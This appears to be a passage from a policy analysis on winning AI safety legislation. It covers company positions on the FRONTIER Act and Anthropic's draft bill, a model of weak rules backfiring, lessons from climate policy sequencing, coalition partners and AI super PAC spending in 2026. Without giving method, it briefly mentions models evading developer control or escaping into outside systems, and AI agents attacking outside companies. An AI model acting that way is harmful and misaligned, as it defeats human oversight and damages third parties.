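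| Main criticism | OpenAI backed only part of the bill | The power to halt a model would be too hard to use | Nobody can enforce it |

#### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

In September, OpenAI backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier AI. According to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could support independent verification. A week earlier, OpenAI had backed California's voluntary scheme for accrediting verifiers.

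Lehane endorsed the audits, so OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill, such as the government's power to suspend a model. Trahan has since rewritten the bill. Besides letting stricter state laws stand, her version would add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau and colleagues report. Organisers should ask OpenAI whether it supports that version before listing the company as a supporter.

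The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that proposals of this kind could lead to capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new ones. It also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up. By that standard, a company's attitude to penalties and compulsory fixes is more informative than its attitude to audits.

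#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by writing a bill, which it showed privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The draft would let the government halt a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

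Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

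*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest criticism. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete for clients without any minimum standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects that competition to produce the cheapest and least bothersome audits possible. A judge deciding whether to halt a model would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that halting it might cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thinks a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get than under existing law, because the draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

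The draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set or update standards for evaluators or for safe models. With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim considers this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly.

Bullock is less hostile to the draft. In thezvi's strongly critical post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thinks the draft improves on the House bill by guaranteeing auditors continuing work and access to information. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

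Bullock suggests an innocent reason for the weak shutdown power: a president could use a stronger power to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The public shares Anthropic's interest in preventing the government from punishing companies for political reasons, but a legislature can guard against abuse without making every emergency order wait for a judge. For example, the law could let an official halt a model for a few days before having to justify the order in court.

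Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would change the bill. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the explanation by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down. He defended court approval as a safeguard against abuse. He also pointed out that the harm thresholds came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. The company was also working on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

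The draft would bind Anthropic in some respects. A judge could halt the company's internal use or public release of a model, and the company would have to report any model that escaped and got into outside systems. The same rules would apply to its large competitors. Critics object mainly to the clauses that restrain states and federal officials.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page commitment to the four layers of control listed in the table. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with President Trump but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

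A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break a promise but face no fine, like a member of Responsible Care that neglected its commitments. The accord is mainly useful to a campaign as evidence. Six companies have said publicly that external auditors and board oversight are reasonable, so they will find it awkward to tell Congress that such duties are impossible. The text also allows for its measures to become law later.

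### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A company may sincerely support a rule that makes things worse. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* shows how, using a model in which one company (the generalist) builds a general-purpose AI system and another (the specialist) adapts it.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how much safety to build in, and finally the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

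In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, S. Let b be the safety that the generalist builds in, and let the companies split the revenue equally. If the remaining constants all equal 1, their profits are:

- Generalist: S/2 − b²
- Specialist: S/2 − (S − b)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. The paper's formulas then give these results:

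| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety built in by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the system's safety, however safe it is on arrival. If the generalist does less safety work, the final product is less safe and brings in less money, so the generalist does its share. If a rule sets a minimum for the specialist alone, the specialist must raise safety to 0.49 from any starting point. The generalist can then skip safety work and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

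The paper proves that some weak minimum has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. The range of harmful minimums widens as the generalist gets a larger share. A minimum at or above the safety level the companies would have reached anyway can't backfire in this way. In a more complex version of the model, where companies also invest in performance, a rule on three specialists lowered safety in two of their three markets.

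Rules on both companies work better because they enforce a bargain that the companies could not otherwise keep. Each would gain if both did more safety work, but once the generalist has done its part, the specialist does better by breaking its promise. The paper suggests this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

The model leaves out competition between generalists and harm to people who aren't customers, so it can't predict how OpenAI and Anthropic would respond to the FRONTIER Act. That bill and Anthropic's draft both avoid the mistake in the table because they regulate the developers of general-purpose models. A law that covered only the businesses using AI would risk making that mistake.

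The generalist's profit is the most useful row for choosing allies. The generalist earns 0.245 under the rule that reduces safety and 0.25 under the rule that doubles it. A developer in that position would welcome either rule, so its endorsement is almost no evidence of which one is better for the public.

### What to accept from a company's preferred version

Campaigners should first compare the company's version of the bill with what it and its rivals already do. A bill that demands less than current practice may still stop companies from backsliding, but it will not make any of them more careful today. Campaigners should then consider the duties on developers separately from the limits on everyone else. If a company supports outside evaluation only in exchange for overriding state law, they can reject that trade and keep the evaluation clause.

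Preemption is a major concession, as DuPont's history suggests. DuPont became cooperative when it expected regulation with or without its consent. State laws now put similar pressure on AI companies, and a federal law that overrode them would remove much of the companies' reason to accept stronger rules later. Cimino fairly replies that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without some preemption. The concession may be worth making if the federal law is stricter than the state laws it replaces and an agency can update it.

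It also matters whose draft negotiations start from. Hashim observes that the FRONTIER Act was a compromise from before the summer's incidents, when AI safety had less political support. If a company known for caution circulates a proposal weaker than the Act, opponents can call any stricter demand extreme. A campaign can avoid this by publishing its own text first and inviting companies to endorse it clause by clause.

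### How far to rely on developers

The argument for working with developers is that rules are hard to pass without them. A company that already complies can show legislators what compliance costs, which makes it harder for rivals to claim that the rule would destroy the industry. Its support may also win over politicians who distrust safety campaigners but listen to business. If campaigners refuse this help on principle, there could be no rule at all.

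The case against working with AI developers is that they can withdraw their support at any time. OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to accepting federal audits in two years, and could reverse its position as quickly if a rival overtook it. A company and its executives can also take conflicting positions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to a political fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's frontier law. A campaign that needs a developer's money or approval may also find it hard to criticise that developer when it proposes a weak bill. The backlash to Anthropic's draft worked partly because critics were free to attack it harshly.

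Smaller developers have the most reason to distrust such an alliance, since the largest companies would be helping to write rules for their future competitors. The thresholds would ease part of this worry. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies. Anthropic's policy framework would cover only developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up below those levels would have no new duties, though it might still worry about facing them as it grows.

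Matt Schruers of CCIA told the panel that Keith reported on that differing state laws hurt small businesses most, an argument the technology industry also makes. His examples were laws on age checks and online privacy, which affect far more companies than frontier safety laws do. Small companies that build on other developers' models may gain from strict duties on those developers, as the specialist does in the backfiring model. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, publicly supported SB 1047.

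Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, which spending thresholds do not resolve. They publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it, but they cannot then see how people use the copies or switch them off. A duty to monitor users or shut down a model would therefore be easy for OpenAI or Anthropic to meet, because they earn most of their money from models on servers they control, but impossible for an open-weight rival of the same size. Such a duty would disadvantage rivals in the way Salop and Scheffman described, even if no one intended it.

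Legislators can limit shutdown duties to copies that the developer controls, as amendments to SB 1047 did after open-weight developers objected. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, which is also a reason to test it more thoroughly before release. An open-weight developer could reasonably accept a duty to do this testing if closed developers had to run the same tests, and if the pass mark depended on the harm a model could do rather than on how its developer distributes it.

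## Order the rules so that early ones create supporters for later ones

An audit law would create jobs for auditors, but most of those future auditors do other work today and have no reason to lobby for the law. Campaigners can sometimes solve this by getting an easier rule passed first, chosen to give somebody a stake in a harder one. Researchers call this policy sequencing, a deliberate use of policy feedback. Most of the evidence for it comes from climate policy.

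### How clean energy policies built support for carbon prices

Many economists regard a carbon price, which charges polluters for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, as the cheapest way to cut emissions. It is also hard to pass, because coal and oil companies would bear costs immediately while everyone else would gain a little, much later. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman advised governments to start with policies that provide benefits instead.

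The paper's main examples are feed-in tariffs, which pay a guaranteed price for renewable electricity, and renewable portfolio standards, which require utilities to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Both give wind and solar companies dependable customers. As these companies grow, they can afford lobbyists, and a carbon price would help them by making their competitors' electricity more expensive. The paper's slogan was "carrots buy sticks". Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) credits Kelsey with another name for the process, the "green spiral". Subsidies may cost more than a carbon price for the same cut in emissions, but Kelsey argues in *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015) that they could still lower the total cost by speeding everything up.

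The portfolio standard is the closest parallel to AI because it requires one industry to buy from another, just as an audit law would require developers to buy from auditors.

The paper's main evidence, as reported by Hulac (2015) in *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, is that 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had adopted some form of carbon price by 2013, and about two-thirds of them already had a feed-in tariff, a portfolio standard or both. But this count includes only places that ended up with a carbon price, so it can't show how often the earlier policies lead to one. The evidence from American states is less favorable. By June 2019, 29 states had enforceable renewable energy mandates, according to *The home state effect* (Meckling and Trachtman, 2023), but only about ten had a carbon price.

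Kelsey pointed out that neither Australia nor the US federal government had strong renewable policies before its carbon pricing plans failed. Australia did have a modest national renewable energy target from 2001. Its parliament repealed the carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect, but kept a reduced version of the target.

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines when large emitters adopted eight types of climate policy. Countries with a national carbon price had nearly always adopted it after the other types, and moving from those policies to a carbon price took between 5 and 18 years on average. Countries with a wider range of earlier policies also tended to set a higher price. This fits the sequencing argument, but plans for a carbon price could also have led to the earlier policies, since a government that expects to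 introduce one may subsidise clean technology first to reduce its impact. The study leaves out several pioneers, including Sweden and Norway, for lack of complete data.

The order of policies may affect voters' support too. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of Swiss voters taken just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law. People who thought existing climate benefits worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, and the link was particularly clear among conservatives. The survey can't show that the benefits changed anyone's mind, and voters narrowly rejected the law.

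### Who did the work in three American states

*Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, by Trachtman, Inal and Meckling, found that the clean energy industry played a smaller part than expected in passing four climate bills in Colorado, Illinois and New York. The study drew on interviews with 32 people about the bills, which passed after Democrats won full control of those states in 2018. If early benefits for an industry create support for later restrictions, clean energy companies should be prominent in campaigns for strict climate laws, but here they concentrated on clauses that affected their own business. Broad coalitions of environmental and community groups did more to pass the bills. The bills also needed unions and electric utilities, which had often opposed climate laws, to support them or at least stay neutral.

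In Illinois, wind and solar developers worried that the 2021 bill's labour standards would reduce their profits. The environmental coalition had been organising since 2014, and one of its advocates said it had about 15 lobbyists where it would once have had three. Unions kept negotiating because the owner of several nuclear plants was threatening to close them if no bill passed. The unions won subsidies for the nuclear plants and delays in closing some fossil fuel plants.

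In Colorado, the utility Xcel supported a bill that required an 80% cut in power-sector emissions by 2030. One interviewee explained that Xcel did so partly because the bill assured it that it would recover its costs and face no unexpected regulation beyond that target.

Most of the interviewees worked for environmental groups and may have overrated their own influence. The study also says little about states where Republicans hold power. But its account of the clean energy industry is a useful warning that auditors might defend the clause that brings them business and leave others to defend the rest of an AI safety bill.

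### How state rules change what companies want from Congress

Early rules can also soften the opposition of the companies they bind. Meckling and Trachtman call one version of this the home state effect, and they tested it on 159 large electric utilities. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency published the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power plants, and opponents sued to stop it. Most utilities stayed out of the case, but the rest divided according to the climate policies of the states where they operated:

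| Utility's position in court | States with weaker climate policies | States with stronger climate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the plan | 27% | 5% |
| Supported the plan | 4% | 13% |

A utility that has already built wind farms to satisfy its state has less to pay under a federal rule. It also has reason to agree with state regulators, who often decide what it can charge. The court case fits the cost explanation better. But Meckling and Trachtman found that a state's Democratic vote share was a better predictor than its policies of which national climate lobbying groups its utilities had joined. Utilities that already supported climate policy may also have made strict state laws easier to pass. However, the Californian utility PG&E opposed its state's renewable standard in 2002 and became more supportive only after adapting to it.

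The effect is probably weaker for AI. Meckling and Trachtman expect it to last longest where companies comply by buying expensive equipment that they keep for decades, whereas an AI developer can disband a safety team in a month. Preemption also matters more for AI. Several people in the electricity industry told Meckling and Trachtman that utilities expected federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed, but AI companies have asked Congress to override state laws. State AI laws may therefore increase developers' support for a federal law without increasing their support for a strict one.

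### The Inflation Reduction Act as a test

Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without any Republican votes. The law offered tax credits, grants and loans for clean energy and avoided a carbon price. Its designers hoped that new factories would create supporters who would defend it. About 85% of the investment was planned for districts represented by Republicans.

In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the grants and loans and made many tax credits expire sooner. Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from one manufacturing credit, and all 17 voted for the bill. The benefits had gone to the right places but hadn't created enough supporters to prevent the cuts.

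*Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy paper by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, compares the 2024 presidential vote in counties that had received clean energy factories with the vote in similar counties that had not. The factories made no detectable difference to support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in any version of the analysis.

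They then interviewed local leaders and workers near two battery plants sponsored by Ford. The plant in Marshall, Michigan, was to bring 1,700 jobs, about one for every 78 people in the county. The plant in Glendale, Kentucky, was to bring 5,000, one for every 22. People in both places welcomed the jobs, but several things kept this from becoming support for the law:

- Local leaders gave most of the credit to their state governments, which had paid for land and infrastructure. In the messages that Bergquist and Shepherd studied, a member of Congress linked a plant to the Act only once, in a tweet. Republican members repeatedly criticised federal electric vehicle policy.
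- The leaders who had attracted the plants cared about those plants and not about clean energy subsidies in general. They thought that their own funding was safe even if Congress repealed the incentives.
- Many future employees did not live there yet. Construction and electrical unions understood the law's role and gained members, but their members move from job to job, and few lived in these rural areas.
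- Opponents already lived nearby. In August 2024, three candidates who had campaigned against the Marshall project won seats on the township board.

Ford's plants are an imperfect test. The company announced the Kentucky one in 2021, before the law existed, and both states had been trying to attract carmakers for decades, so residents who credited their state were partly right. In December 2025, Ford said it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

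Driscoll (2025) still defends the sequence in *Laying Green Groundwork*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He argues that the Act could have prepared the way for a carbon price with more time, and he wants Congress to restore it. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law earlier would have helped, since its passage probably did not determine when either plant was built.

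Some of the law survived the 2025 bill, which Driscoll notes increased support for making solar wafers and other components. Congress also kept credits for nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels, but the credit for electric car buyers ended within three months. Unlike car buyers, the industries that kept their credits were already organised and had Republican allies. An AI safety campaign should therefore prefer early rules that strengthen existing organisations over rules that depend on future employees.

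The Act also had a procedural weakness that most safety rules would not share. Congress passed it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by simple majority, and later used the same procedure to cut it back. Senate rules keep most regulation out of such bills, so repealing a federal audit requirement would normally take 60 Senate votes.

### Patashnik on why some reforms last

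The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms for years after they became law. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argued that a reform lasts if it breaks up the institutions that served the old system and leads companies to make investments that depend on the new one.

Airline deregulation removed the old system's regulator and gave companies a stake in the new system. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal control over fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and new companies entered the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had long shut out new airlines, closed at the end of 1984, so anyone who wanted the old system back no longer had an agency to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lasted less well. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the congressional committees that had granted those breaks were still free to grant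 new ones, and gradually did. The taxpayers who had gained from the simpler system were too scattered to stop them.

Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about policies that provoke opposition, as the battery plant did in Marshall. Both books suggest asking what people will do differently once an AI rule is in force. For example, developers might rebuild their release process around outside tests, and repeal would then waste their spending as well as the evaluators'. A rule that only adds a document to a company's website gives nobody such a reason to defend it.

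### Callander's race between policymakers and the industry

Passing rules in sequence takes time, and Callander explains why delay may help the industry. Policymakers don't yet know which AI rules would work best, and they learn mainly by seeing what happens when people use the technology. But wider use also gives AI companies more money, employees and political power. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop them. Callander cites the crypto industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

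He makes the argument in words, without equations, but some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that a better-informed rule achieves more of the possible benefit and that its chance of passing falls each year:

| When Congress acts | Share of possible benefit | Chance of passing | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| In two years | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| In four years | 80% | 20% | 16% |
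| In two years, with an incident reporting law passed now | 70% | 40% | 28% |

On these figures, a short wait is slightly better than acting now, and a long wait is worse. The last row assumes that incident reports help policymakers learn faster and gain some allies. A sequence is worthwhile only if its early rules help policymakers learn faster or gain allies.

Callander suggests ways to slow the growth of the industry's political power. Congress could choose which agency will regulate AI before companies start looking for a friendly one. It could also block mergers between the AI companies with the most money and those with the most employees and public sympathy, though that would be far more disruptive than an audit rule.

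But the industry's influence does not always grow. Politicians became more willing to regulate AI after AI agents attacked outside companies in summer 2026. Early rules can also do damage. Callander himself warns that the first companies in a market lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which can shut out better methods. Sceptics who think severe harms are unlikely would see little risk in waiting for evidence.

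### A possible sequence for AI

The order below is an inference from climate policy, accounting and Callander's argument. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Rule | Who gains a stake | How the sequence can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans | Researchers, journalists and investors who use the plans; developers that already publish them | The plans are too vague to use, or legislators decide that they have dealt with AI |
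| Incident reporting | Insurers, security firms and businesses that use AI | Developers report little, or the agency keeps the reports secret |
| Government purchasing conditions | Evaluators that check the products; suppliers that have paid to qualify | A new administration drops the conditions |
| Accredited evaluators | Accredited firms and their staff | Nobody has to hire them |
| Compulsory audits | Audit firms with a guaranteed income; developers that have already paid to comply | Exemptions multiply, or the auditors have what they want and stop campaigning |
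| Power to halt a model | The public and organisations that a model could harm | No industry profits from it, and developers and auditors may oppose it |

Disclosure rules cost developers little, but almost nobody earns an income from them, so their supporters start out weak. Those supporters can grow stronger as they use the information. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. Community groups, journalists and state officials came to rely on the figures. When the Environmental Protection Agency let many factories file shorter reports in 2006, a group of states sued because they wanted the data, though they had no profit at stake. Congress restored the full requirement in 2009.

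Besides helping insurers, incident reporting speeds up the learning that Callander's policymakers need. But if several years of honest reporting turned up few serious incidents, legislators would have less reason to make audits compulsory next.

Purchasing conditions are the nearest equivalent to the climate subsidies, because they bring some firms paying customers. Since 2011, the federal programme FedRAMP has required cloud services to pass a security review before agencies can use them, and accredited private firms carry out many of the assessments. The programme began as an executive policy, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Companies often complained that approval was slow and expensive, which is hardest on small suppliers.

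A president or governor can often set such conditions without a new law, avoiding the veto points that stop most bills, but a successor can remove them just as easily. In April 2025, for example, the Trump administration replaced its predecessor's guidance on how agencies should buy AI. Evaluators would need to win enough clients and allies in one term to get the conditions into a statute before the next one begins.

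States have not followed this order. California decided to accredit evaluators and register auditors without requiring developers to hire them, while Illinois went straight to compulsory audits. If California's evaluators find few clients, the state could require an audit from developers that sell AI to it, which would create demand without a general mandate. If developers in Illinois struggle to find competent auditors, other states will have reason to build up the profession before requiring audits.

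The sequence is most likely to fail at the step from compulsory audits to the power to halt a model. A carbon price helps wind companies by making their rivals' product more expensive, but auditors gain nothing when a government halts a model, and they may lose a client. Like Xcel, they could support strict rules only up to the point that suits them. Rival developers might gain from a halt, which is a reason to distrust their advice about when to order one. Support would have to come mainly from voters and from organisations that a dangerous model could harm, such as hospitals and banks.

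### When to depart from the sequence

If a country moved at the same pace on AI as others did on carbon pricing, its last rule would come 5 to 18 years after the early ones. Anyone who expects dangerous models sooner than that should not leave the power to halt them until last. A legislature could pass a narrow emergency power early, limited to a few days and a short list of severe harms, and decide later whether to extend it. An accident may also make a strict rule possible before it has any organised supporters. Campaigners should take that chance, then quickly recruit people who will defend the rule after public attention moves on.

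Another approach is to put several steps into one law with different start dates. Campaigners then don't have to win a new vote for each step, but opponents have years to remove the later duties before anyone earns a living from them. The delayed audits in California's SB 53 were removed before the bill even passed.

Opponents can also see where a sequence leads. Someone who thinks a mild disclosure law will end in government control over model releases has good reason to fight it. Hiding the later steps would be dishonest, but campaigners can offer to review the evidence before each one and propose only rules that would be justified even if nothing followed. Such rules also limit the damage if the sequence stalls, because a country that never gets beyond incident reporting would still know more about how AI systems fail.

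## Join business allies with voters, workers and campaign money

Insurers, auditors and developers can give a safety campaign money and expert witnesses, but very few votes. The few hundred jobs that a strict federal audit law might support would average about one per House district. Business allies may also stop campaigning once they win the provision they profit from, as clean energy companies tended to do in the states. No industry profits from a power to halt dangerous models. A campaign therefore needs partners with members in many districts and their own reasons to care about the rest of the bill.

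### What each partner wants

| Partner | What it adds | What it mainly wants | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | Employers in every district | Reliable products, and someone else to pay when they fail | They resist duties on users of AI |
| Unions | Members, staff and campaign volunteers | Protection for jobs and a say over AI at work | A rule on frontier models saves no jobs |
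| Parents' and faith groups | Sympathetic witnesses, with members in both parties | Protection for children from harmful chatbots | The worst chatbots may come from small companies |
| Opponents of data centres | Local organisation and strong feeling | No new data centre nearby | Blocking a building doesn't make a model safer |
| National-security conservatives | Republican votes in Congress | Security against China | They fear slowing American developers |

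Businesses that use AI have a financial interest in safer models. Suppose a hospital group pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model that schedules treatment, and a fault in the model leads to $5 million of claims. If the group's insurance excludes AI and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the group must pay the other $4.8 million. It would benefit from a rule that made developers test models and report faults, and from a liability law that overrode that limit.

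The same hospitals would resist having to audit their own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by giving the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that calls for AI liability rules, compulsory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models, as Lau and colleagues report. An organiser might still have to create an association of companies with uninsured losses, since Leadership Now Project isn't one, perhaps starting with insurance brokers' clients whose policies now exclude AI.

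Unions bring the most people. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, has about 15 million members. Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, compares overriding state AI laws to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement that many American workers blame for factory closures. A duty to test whether models can help make biological weapons does not protect a call-centre worker's job, so unions will usually want something more in return for their support. Ball's story about the teachers' union is a reason for campaigners to be careful about what they offer. They can support a separate bill on AI at work, which is safer than giving a safety agency powers over employment.

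Some religious leaders already fear an AI catastrophe. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous systems smarter than humans that nobody could control. Parents' groups are generally more concerned about chatbots that encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. Companies too small to count as frontier developers can make such chatbots, so a law that covers only frontier developers might give these groups no gains to report to their members.

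Opponents of data centres are well organised locally. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Opponents complain mostly about electricity, water and land. A developer that loses one site can train the same model somewhere else. Construction unions have reason to support data centres because their members would build them.

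National-security conservatives are hard to replace because a safety bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate. Many of them want tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add such limits to the annual defence bill. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Nathaniel Moran of Texas as its Republican co-chair. These conservatives may accept strict security rules for developers but prefer to keep audit reports secret, while civil society groups want them published.

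### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through super PACs. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
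|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| New York's 12th District primary | $15 million for Alex Bores | $8 million against him |

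Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost that Democratic primary in June even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The result was hardly a vote against AI safety, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on the issue and, according to Leicht in *The Flood*, had been the presumptive nominee from the start. The contest had a clearer effect on donors. After OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, later said he would not donate again.

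Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election also failed. Its network backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, so Congress will have two new members with experience drafting AI legislation.

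#### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but a group can raise its win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. Suppose one network supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It should expect about 41 wins, or 85%, even if its money changes nothing. A network that supports 17 candidates with a 60% chance each should expect about 10 wins, or 59%. These odds are invented, but they show that both networks could have had the same win rates without influencing any race.

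Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. These super PACs spent much more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and money may matter more.

Successful candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

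Campaign spending can influence legislators in ways that election results don't show. Leicht reports that the spending has led congressional leaders to discourage members from taking any position on AI. If a member quietly drops a safety bill to avoid attack advertisements, the super PAC has succeeded without spending anything in that member's district. A better measure than election results would compare how legislators with similar earlier records vote on AI bills in 2027, depending on whether they had a network's support. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the networks choose candidates they already expect to agree with them.

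#### Where the counts differ

Public First's $63 million is its own figure. The two networks' totals add up to about $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that lists $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference probably comes from other spending, such as the advertisements for Donalds, who was running for governor. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the Bores primary at $21.3 million, slightly less than the $23 million in the table. Estimates of the support for Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, apparently because reporters included different committees.

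White's *Election results* also shows $92.4 million going to competitive general election races. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sledge, because the figure includes money from the crypto industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million over the election cycle. AI money was modest compared with Fairshake's spending or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk alone spent.

### What the exit polls say about priorities

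Hostility to the AI industry may have mattered more in the 2026 elections than the industry's money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republicans. Reason based the headline of *It was a data center election after all* (2026) on an exit poll in which most voters called data centres a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

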